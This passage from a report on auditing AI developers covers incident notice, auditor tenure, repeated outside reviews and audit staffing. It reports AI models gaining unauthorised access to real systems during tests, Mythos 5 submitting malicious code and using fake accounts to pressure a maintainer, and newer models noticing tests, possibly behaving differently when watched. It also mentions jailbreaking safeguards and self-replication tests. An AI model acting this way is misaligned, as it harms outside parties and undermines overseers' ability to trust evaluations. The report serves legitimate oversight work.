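| Conditions not affected | The complaints procedure and the team that runs it |
| Tests run | Both versions ranked the same 10,000 past applications; the impact ratio for women went from 0.95 to 0.94, and for applicants over fifty from 0.93 to 0.88 |
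| Tests not run | Applications in Polish; the way recruiters use the new rankings |
| The firm's assessment | Material change, because 0.88 is below the agreed limit of 0.90 |
| Way back | The firm can restore the old version until 30 June |
| Reply needed | The auditor's decision by 26 April |

The line for tests not run is as important as the results, because the auditor uses it to decide where to begin. The auditor then replies in writing with one of three decisions: the old conclusion stands, part of it needs a new test, or the certificate lapses on the release date. If the developer changes the plan after that, it must send a new notice.

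If the developer doesn't send notice of a change, the auditor may learn of it only when an automated check raises an alarm, and then has to find out what changed and why.

### Notice of incidents

A developer should tell its auditor about a serious incident no later than it tells the authorities, which in Illinois means within 72 hours. The first notice can be short, but it should give the time, the system and version, the known harm, and whether the incident is ongoing. It should also confirm that routine log deletion has stopped. A fuller account can follow within a few weeks, and near misses can go into a monthly list.

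If the auditor learns about an incident from the news, the certificate may have been wrong for weeks, and the evidence may be gone. Early notice also helps the developer. Charnock and colleagues expect investigations to move faster when evaluators already know the company's systems and have legal agreements in place.

Auditors have to report incidents too. OpenAI has described incidents at outside evaluators in which a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the public internet. An auditor who handles a powerful model therefore needs a phone number that someone at the developer answers, even at night. The auditor should also call that number about dangerous findings, such as a way to steal the model's weights, instead of saving them for the report.

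### Questions during the work

Auditors send questions throughout an audit, and the contract should set a deadline for answers, perhaps five working days for routine requests and one for urgent ones. Without deadlines, a developer can avoid a difficult question by delaying until the audit ends, without refusing to answer. A shared list of questions, with the date of each answer, will show whether the developer is getting slower.

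Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give evaluators any additional information they request, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. If the reason is inadequate, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if the software firm refused without good reason to provide rejection rates by age, the report would state that the firm withheld the data and that the auditor couldn't support the firm's claim, rather than that no evidence of age bias had emerged. Disputes about what is reasonable should go quickly to an independent mediator so that they don't delay the rest of the audit.

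### Correcting factual errors

Before publishing, the auditor sends the developer a draft and gives it a fixed period, such as ten working days, to point out mistakes and provide evidence. Without this step, the developer could use a single wrong version number as an excuse to dismiss the report.

A company that reviews a draft audit report may try to negotiate its conclusions. Pointing out that the auditor tested version 4.1 after version 4.2 had been released corrects the report, but complaining that a finding will alarm customers does not. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record, so that readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditor answered. An oversight body could also compare the draft with the final version and ask about any finding that became milder without new evidence.

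### Who receives the report

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies would get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary. If the company writes its own summary, the auditor attests that it is fair. The table applies this scheme to the ranking tool, with suggested dates.

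| Recipient | Version | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software firm's board and responsible executives | Full | On completion | Nothing, except the names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| Engineers making repairs | Redacted | Same day | Findings unrelated to their work |
| The regulator | Full if the law requires it, otherwise redacted | Within 30 days | Trade secrets, if redacted |
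| The supermarket | Redacted | Within 30 days | Source code, security details and other customers' data |
| The model provider | Extract | Within 30 days, or immediately if dangerous | Everything except findings about its model |
| Applicants and the public | Summary | Within 60 days | Detailed evidence |

Even the shortest version of an audit report has to give the date, the model version, the scope, the assurance level, the conclusion and the conditions under which it lapses. A reader who sees only "passed" can't tell whether the result still applies. When a certificate lapses, the notice should go to everyone who received the original report, including the public.

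Charnock and colleagues want frontier developers to be more open, with detailed public reports at least every quarter that list any recommendations the company hasn't yet addressed. Those recommendations would be hard for a company to ignore because they would reappear in each report.

### Tracking repairs

Someone at the developer has to be responsible for each finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee be formally accountable for the company's response, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt, how it plans to do so and what progress it has made. OpenAI did part of this when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, recording which of its outside reviewers' recommendations it had followed and why it had rejected the others.

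A shared register of findings can record how serious each problem is, who is responsible for it, the deadline, the proposed repair and the result of a new test. The developer reports progress every month, but only the auditor should be able to close an entry. Otherwise a problem may be marked "fixed" because an engineer changed some code, even though nobody checked whether the change worked. The auditor should also reopen an entry if the fault returns in a later version.

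When a company is late in fixing a serious problem, the auditor should report this to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues propose that, in the longer term, auditors also report particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to deal with them. The contract has to permit this explicitly, since a general confidentiality clause could prevent the auditor from warning anyone outside the company.

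### When another company makes the change

According to ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), most organisations acquire AI systems instead of building them, and these systems can change in real time. The organisation responsible for the audit may therefore be the last to learn of a change. In the hiring example, a New York supermarket would be responsible for having a current bias audit, but the software firm runs the tool and a third company controls the model inside it.

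Delays add up along this chain. Suppose the model provider gives 60 days' notice of a retirement, the software firm spends three weeks choosing a replacement before it tells the supermarket, and the supermarket takes another week to tell its auditor. The auditor then has 32 days, less than the seven weeks in the earlier example. If the software firm forwards the notice on the day it arrives, the auditor can reserve time while the firm is still choosing.

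The supermarket's contract can require the firm to forward the provider's notices within one working day, let the auditor test the new version before release, and, if the provider still offers the old version, keep it running until the review ends. The firm should check that its agreement with the provider lets it share notices with an auditor. The auditor can also watch the provider's public retirement page.

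None of this binds the model provider, which can rewrite its notice policy and will rarely negotiate with a small customer. The supermarket should decide in advance what to do if a change arrives without warning. For example, recruiters could go back to reading every application until the auditor finishes an event review. A manual fallback is expensive, but without one the supermarket would have to choose between stopping recruitment and using a tool that no current audit covers.

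If the auditor traces a bias to the language model, the model's provider may be the only one able to correct the cause, and the provider's other customers may have the same problem. The supermarket's contract should therefore let the auditor report the fault to the provider without revealing any applicant's data.

### How long one auditor should stay

An auditor who returns every year learns which records are reliable, who knows what, and where earlier repairs failed. Good access can partly make up for a shorter relationship. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed part of Anthropic's monitoring in 2026, its reviewer took less than three weeks on site to find a flaw that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

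Familiarity can also make an auditor lenient. People hesitate to criticise colleagues they have worked with for years, and an auditor who approved a control in the past may not want to admit that it never worked. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, and the evidence on whether changing auditors helps is mixed:

- Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), found lower-quality reports when an audit firm was in its second or third year with a client than in years four to eight. They found no decline from year nine onwards.
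- Cameran and colleagues, in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), studied Italy, where the law forces companies to change audit firms. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.
- Carey and Simnett, in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), looked at the individual in charge of each audit in Australia. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive.

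These studies compare companies that differ in other ways and use indirect measures of quality. Together, they suggest that a new audit firm needs several years to become fully effective, and that leniency is a greater risk with a long-serving individual auditor than with a long-serving firm. No comparable research exists on AI auditors.

The law reflects both concerns. The United States requires a listed company to change its lead audit partner after five years but lets it keep the same firm. The EU generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer. The Digital Services Act limits auditors of the largest online platforms to ten consecutive years. Those audits began only in 2023, so the limit can't force a change until 2033. Ten years would be a long time for an AI developer. Under such a rule, a firm that began auditing a developer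 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, could stay until 2032.

Cooling-off periods are meant to address a related risk, that auditors will go easy on a possible future employer. Charnock and colleagues cite American rules that impose a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work at a bank they supervised, and a similar wait on senior financial auditors. The Digital Services Act applies the idea to audit firms, which must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They would still let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks in an audit, though not lead it, because few people have the necessary skills.

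Rotating auditors and requiring cooling-off periods don't remove an auditor's fear of losing access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, funding and model access behind them had at most partial independence. The study rated each project's independence from documents and didn't measure whether anyone softened a finding. But an auditor whose access depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, however recently the auditor was appointed.

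A fixed term of about six years would reduce that pressure if the contract couldn't be renewed and the developer couldn't end it over an unfavourable finding, because leniency could no longer win the auditor another contract from the same company. It would also leave several productive years after the initial learning period. The lead auditor could change halfway through, after working alongside the successor for a few months. Before the term ends, the next firm should repeat a sample of the old firm's tests with the same access. This would pass on knowledge that isn't in the files, and any large difference in results would reveal a mistake by one of the firms while both are still there to explain it.

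## What repeated outside reviews have found

Outsiders have rarely audited a commercial AI product, published the results and later checked whether the company had fixed the problems. The best-known case involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Reviewers of frontier developers have since had much deeper access, but they have rarely repeated the same measurement.

### Face analysis after Gender Shades

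In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Their study, Gender Shades, used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through newer versions of the companies' products in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. In both audits, the researchers had the same black-box access as any customer. The table gives the share of people whose gender each product got wrong.

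| Company | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Microsoft and Megvii nearly eliminated their errors on the audit's photographs of darker-skinned women, while IBM only halved its errors. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to IBM's and Megvii's from the year before. Amazon made 85 errors on the 271 photographs of these women and Microsoft made about four, a difference too large to be due to chance.

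The study's design can't prove that the first audit caused the gains. To separate the audit's effect from general progress in the technology, a researcher would subtract the improvement at unaudited companies from the improvement at audited ones. Raji and Buolamwini tested the unaudited companies, Amazon and Kairos, only once, so they couldn't measure how much those companies had improved. Both companies might have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

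The audited companies also weren't a random sample, and any of them may have been preparing a better version before the audit. The gains were largest for the group that the audit had highlighted, which could reflect the audit's influence or the fact that this group had the most room for improvement. Since both rounds used the same portraits, a company could have improved on well-lit official photographs without doing much better on security camera footage.

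The retest is much better evidence about the repairs themselves. A customer who read only that IBM had released a new version couldn't have known that it still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini still found it difficult to turn audits into accountability.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's early reviews

Anthropic, which publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its own models, has the longest public series of outside reviews of any frontier developer. In its first full Risk Report, published in February 2026, the company said it expected to publish one every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, treats this interval as a commitment under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing such risks. The second report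 came out on 14 August, about six months after the first.

METR has reviewed these reports and their predecessors. The series began in October 2025 with a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the company's summer models as practice for future obligations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared the same day. METR had seen drafts with and without redactions, received written answers and interviewed staff. Both sides revised their documents before publication.

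The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a corrected one dated 3 March, and published both reviews with a list of the differences. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during the reviews. Publishing both reviews is good practice because readers can see what was wrong with the first version and what the developer changed.

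METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed one section of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

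METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report during that time that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* updated for Anthropic's planned corrections did not cover that model.

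METR checked those written corrections and promised to review the report again if the published text differed in a way that mattered. That settles whether Anthropic fixed its report, but a reviewer would have to examine the next survey to know whether it was any better.

### The August report

The second Risk Report was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also raised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

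That correction is a good argument for recurring reports, since the February verdict had depended on a safeguard that had a gap. However, readers can't directly compare the two reports' ratings. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between the two reports, so a different rating may not mean a different risk.

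*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the report's misalignment rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

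Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. The main reason they gave was that the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which are meant to keep a capable model from doing harm. They made three criticisms:

- The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.
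- Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The last criticism shows the value of seeing the unredacted report, because someone who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than the full evidence justified.

The reason for agreeing also affects how long the verdict can last. Because the verdict depends on the models' limited abilities, it lapses as soon as the developer has a substantially more capable model. If it had depended on strong safeguards instead, it might still have applied to a new model that kept them.

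### How late the reviews were

Anthropic's August report describes its models as of 15 July 2026. The table counts the days from then.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section | 97 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research | 113 |

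Mythos 5.1, the successor to the strongest model Anthropic had released by July, had been in use for seven weeks when the first review appeared and nine weeks when the second did. Opus 5 also came out after 15 July. Anyone who used METR's reviews in the autumn to judge Anthropic's current models was therefore reading about older ones.

Anthropic took 30 of the 97 days to publish its report, and the review followed 67 days later. If the review had come out on the same day as the report, as METR's first one did in 2025, readers would have had an outside opinion 18 days before Mythos 5.1. Anthropic would have had to share a nearly finished draft weeks earlier. Sharing a draft early is probably the easiest way to shorten the delay, since the reviewers needed only the report.

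A broader METR pilot had a similar delay. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, 64 days later. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that the pilot had shown how to assess a whole company periodically, which it considered much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Company-wide assessment does cover models that only staff can use. But METR had completed only one round by then, so it had yet to show that it could repeat the review.

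### Deeper access and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then, a level of ability meant to raise concern before the danger arrives.

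METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Because it described October, its findings were at most about five weeks old on publication. That is much shorter than 97 or 113 days, and it suggests that reviewers already inside a company can report their findings while they are still current.

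The deeper access gave METR evidence that it couldn't fully share with readers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have weighed the evidence differently, and outsiders can't check this because they can't see it.

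Anthropic removed nothing from the shallow review in October and a great deal from the deep one in November. Deeper reviews will probably often have more removed, because the secrets that make a review informative are also the ones a company least wants its competitors to read. A second group, such as a regulator or another auditor, should therefore see the full version.

In September, before the November reviews, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quoted Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, who expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Edwards also warned that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. The reviews offer some reassurance, since METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. But the embedded team had only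 just started, and such influence would take longer to develop.

### An incident found while preparing for a review

Outside review had one of its clearest effects on a frontier developer before the reviewers had reported anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

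Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company's staff noticed a set that the earlier search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no incidents as serious beyond the same four.

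An internal team can stop searching when it thinks it has enough, but if it has to hand over a complete file, it may discover that something is missing. An auditor can get the same benefit with little effort by asking for a full list of records before asking for any particular one. The conclusion that there were only four incidents still comes from Anthropic's own search, in which its own model did the reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes the company made after the first disclosures and describes its plan for an independent review by METR.

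### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, repeats its tests across generations of AI models. The tests cover subjects including hacking, biology and the ability to evade human control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems that the institute examined from November 2023 onward. Unless the report states otherwise, AISI ran each task ten times per model.

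Tests of this kind are useful for tracking how quickly abilities change. The best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and over 40% by mid-2025. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. By May 2026, AISI had reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before.

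These figures are for the best model at each date, regardless of developer. A government can use them to judge how urgent the problem is, but not to check whether a particular developer fixed a particular fault. AISI says the report isn't meant for comparing individual models or developers.

AISI's tests of safeguards come closer to checking whether developers fixed earlier problems. For some kinds of dangerous request, its experts needed only minutes to get past one model's safeguards but several hours, about 40 times as much effort, for a model released six months later. They still found a weakness in every system they tested. This comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't establish how fast safeguards improve in general, or that AISI's earlier findings caused the improvement.

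According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. Outsiders can therefore seldom follow a fault from discovery to repair. The developers may have fixed dozens of problems between rounds, but the public can see only the trend.

### Retesting after the Mythos 5 incident

A test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 is a partial exception. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's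 maintainer to accept it.

When AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave as badly as the older ones outside a test. Replaying a known incident works less well as a check on a fix once a model can recognise the scenario.

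Attacks in nine of 43 runs give a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. If a newer model completed 43 runs without an attack, that would be strong evidence of improvement under test conditions. But a model that attacked in 2% of runs would still have a 42% chance of completing all 43 without an attack, and a model in wide use might face such situations thousands of times.

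The incident also led AISI to stop allowing open internet access as standard in its hacking tests. This makes the tests safer, but it means that earlier and later results aren't fully comparable.

A series of reviews can also miss a round. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without prior testing by AISI, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit the model to AISI but gave similar American organisations access. AISI's nearly three years of earlier tests did not entitle it to test the new model.

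### Did repetition change behaviour?

| Reviews | Basis for repeating them | What changed | Who checked the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2017 and 2018 | The researchers' own decision | All three audited companies released more accurate versions | Raji and Buolamwini, with the same photographs |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports, from 2025 | Company policy for the reports; changing terms for the reviews | Anthropic corrected drafts and later gave deeper access | METR, for the corrected text |
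| AISI on successive models, from 2023 | Cooperation between AISI and developers | Some newer models had stronger safeguards | AISI, by attacking the newer models |

None of these series had a guaranteed next round, unlike the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. Anthropic's reports come closest, because the company has set itself an interval. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewer, but this does not guarantee that a review will take place. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review.

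Other reviews have been one-off exercises. For example, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, describes a three-week pilot that found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI later reported that it had extended its monitoring.

Companies did change things after outsiders examined them, but only the face-analysis study repeated the same test on the products themselves and published figures for each company. It also had the most limited access. The photographs cost little to reuse, and the researchers could buy the service without asking anyone. METR's reviewers saw far more, but their access, questions and criteria changed from one review to the next, so their conclusions are not repeated measurements of one quantity. METR does regularly measure how long a software task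 each new Claude model can complete, and it used those results in its March review. Those results measure the models' abilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards.

The cause of the changes at Anthropic is as uncertain as in the face-analysis study. METR had criticised the company's evidence for months before it got employee-like access, so the reviews may have helped. But the decision to grant that access also followed the security incidents, a public promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of stronger outside assessment, and the White House accord, all within about three months. The corrections to the risk reports are easier to attribute to METR, because it published its objections to the original text alongside its review of the corrected version.

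## Staff, computing and capacity on the auditor's side

An auditor who starts hiring when a developer announces a new model will probably finish the review long after the release, so continuous auditing needs a standing team. Auditing one frontier developer plausibly takes about 5,900 hours a year, or four full-time people. Auditing a tool like the supermarket's takes far less time.

### Who does the work

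Brundage and colleagues want the audit team to have a lead auditor, who also answers for subcontractors' work. They also want deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. The table uses invented hours to show how such a team might divide a 3,000-hour deep audit of a frontier developer.

| Role | Hours | Main work |
|---|---|---|
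| Lead auditor | 400 | Sets the scope, resolves disagreements and signs the report |
| Evaluation engineers | 900 | Build and run tests, and confirm that the tested model is the one in service |
| Governance reviewers | 600 | Read records and interview staff |
| Security specialists | 400 | Test who can reach the weights and alter the logs |
| Subject specialists | 300 | Judge, for example, whether a model's laboratory instructions would work |
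| Statistician | 200 | Sets sample sizes and works out which conclusions the results support |
| Lawyer and editor | 200 | Handle access terms, redactions and the developer's corrections |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. No auditor could do this for a company with thousands of employees, but the idea makes a good checklist. The lead auditor can list the jobs at the developer that affect each claim, write down who on the audit team can cover each job, and hire a specialist for a week to fill any gap. Chiodo also thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, since auditors mainly need access to people. If so, the governance reviewers should spend more of their 600 hours on interviews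 than on reading.

Few organisations employ all these people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional services firms work with specialised AI evaluators, either as contractor and subcontractor or in a consortium. For security, the lead auditor can draw on an established industry of penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. The danger is that the lead auditor merely lends their name to an audit that a subcontractor carries out. Making the lead auditor sign the findings helps, because it ties their reputation to work they might otherwise barely read.

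The team also needs someone on call for incidents. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock would take 8,760 hours a year, the working time of nearly six people. It's much cheaper to have a rota in which one person at a time carries the phone and can call in colleagues, but those colleagues must have time set aside for the review that follows an incident.

### Computing and expert time

Detecting a changed model through its API can cost as little as a few dollars a year. Testing agents costs far more because the model may work on a single task for hours. The cost is roughly the number of tasks times the attempts per task times the cost per attempt. With 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and $20 an attempt (all invented figures), testing one model costs $40,000. Testing both the old and new versions at each of four releases would cost $320,000 a year.

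Real computing budgets are of a similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, lists a July 2026 grant of $600,000 for computing on its *Funders* page. In March 2026 a thief stole a key to METR's account with a model developer and used about $600,000 worth of computing in three weeks. METR (2026) reports that it didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations routinely use so much computing.

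The developer had granted METR those credits for free. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but makes significant use of free tokens from them. This keeps testing affordable, but a developer could halt the tests by no longer providing tokens, just as it could by withdrawing access. The audit contract should therefore fix an amount of computing for the whole term. The UK's AI Security Institute is better protected because, according to its *About* page, it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, although that can't replace access to a closed model that runs only on its developer's servers.

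Expert time can cost more than computing. To interpret a model's score, testers often need to know how long the same task takes a person. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. Timing five hackers on it would take 100 hours, and timing them on 20 such tasks would take 2,000, two-thirds of the deep audit. The auditor can reuse the human times for later models as long as the tasks don't leak.

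Attacking a model's safeguards takes less time but requires specialized skills. The institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT.

### Protecting what the auditor holds

An auditor with access to unreleased models is an attractive target for thieves. The key stolen from METR was on a researcher's personal cloud server, which ran a largely AI-written app. A fault in the app silently switched off its login check, and the attacker asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the key.

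In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data. Some of that data was output from sensitive models and shouldn't have been in the viewer's database. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR believes no attacker used it.

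METR's response shows what a small organisation must do to handle sensitive material securely. It hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer, brought in outside consultants, and separated its public systems from its internal ones. An auditor needs these people before it can accept any sensitive files, even if it conducts few audits.

Security also limits how an auditor can assign its staff. METR sorts its data into four levels, from published results up to trade secrets such as training methods and release dates, and puts information barriers around the top two. If an auditor of five competing developers does the same, it can't freely move people to whichever client is busiest.

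### What automation saves and what it adds

Some audit work is impossible without software. For example, the first scan in Anthropic's search for security incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At two minutes each, reading them would have taken about 307,000 hours, or a year's work for 200 people.

An auditor could instead check the software by reading a random sample of 3,000 transcripts, which would take 100 hours. Even if the sample contained no missed incidents, the software could still have missed incidents in as many as 0.1% of transcripts, or about 9,200 of the 9.2 million. The auditor would also need to plant known incidents in the records and count how many the software finds.

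Software can also rerun old tests, compare settings and collect logs, but people have to repair tests that stop working, investigate alarms and check whether an automated grader has changed. Reviewing flagged failures took up most of the labour in Paul and Nandy's trial. METR had to eliminate "noise" alerts after the March theft, and it now formally reviews the security of apps that researchers put online.

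Automation saves auditors more time on collecting evidence than on judging it. If an auditor buys monitoring software and cuts its senior staff, it will have fewer people who can interpret a larger number of alarms.

### How many people five developers need

The estimate starts with four assumptions about one frontier developer's year:

- one deep audit of 3,000 hours
- four event reviews of 600 hours each
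- ten hours of monitoring a week, or 520 hours
- 1,500 chargeable hours for each member of the audit staff

The first three add up to 5,920 hours. Five developers need 29,600 hours, which is the work of about 20 people.

The 1,500 hours per auditor exclude time not spent on client work. A 40-hour week gives 2,080 hours a year. Eight weeks of holidays and sickness reduce that to 1,760, and training, recruitment and developing new tests take another 260. Auditors who do a lot of research will have fewer chargeable hours. If each auditor has 1,200, the same work needs 25 people.

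Recent work by METR gives better figures for event reviews. METR's *Updates* page records that one person spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and two people spent three weeks testing OpenAI's, or 120 and 240 person-hours at 40 hours a week. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three people investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is about 144 person-hours if they worked eight hours a day.

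These times may leave out preparation and writing, and each review was narrow. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, didn't cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans for repairs. So 240 hours is a reasonable minimum for a focused review, while 600 is more realistic for a new model that needs a full set of tests.

There is no equally good figure for the deep audit, but two comparisons give a range. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, includes rules for calculating audit time. Its older counterpart for information security starts from 18.5 auditor days, or about 150 hours, for the first audit of an organisation with roughly 1,000 people in scope. Such an audit examines procedures and doesn't test models. At the high end, EconoTimes reported that six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. They would provide 9,000 hours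 if all six worked full-time for a year. The 3,000 hours assumed for a deep audit is between the two, and can be checked against the first such audit.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Yearly work for each developer | Hours | People for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| One deep audit, four event reviews of 600 hours | 5,920 | 20 |
| The same, with eight event reviews | 8,320 | 28 |
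| Two deep audits, four event reviews | 8,920 | 30 |
| Two deep audits, eight event reviews | 11,320 | 38 |
| One deep audit, four event reviews of 240 hours | 4,480 | 15 |
| The same, with eight event reviews | 5,440 | 18 |

Doubling the release rate raises the number of people needed from 20 to 28, only about 40%, because the deep audit and the monitoring stay the same. With the shorter reviews, the increase is about 20%. An auditor who expects more releases can save a lot of staff time by limiting each review to what has changed. A narrow review may miss side effects elsewhere in the model, so the next deep audit should look for them.

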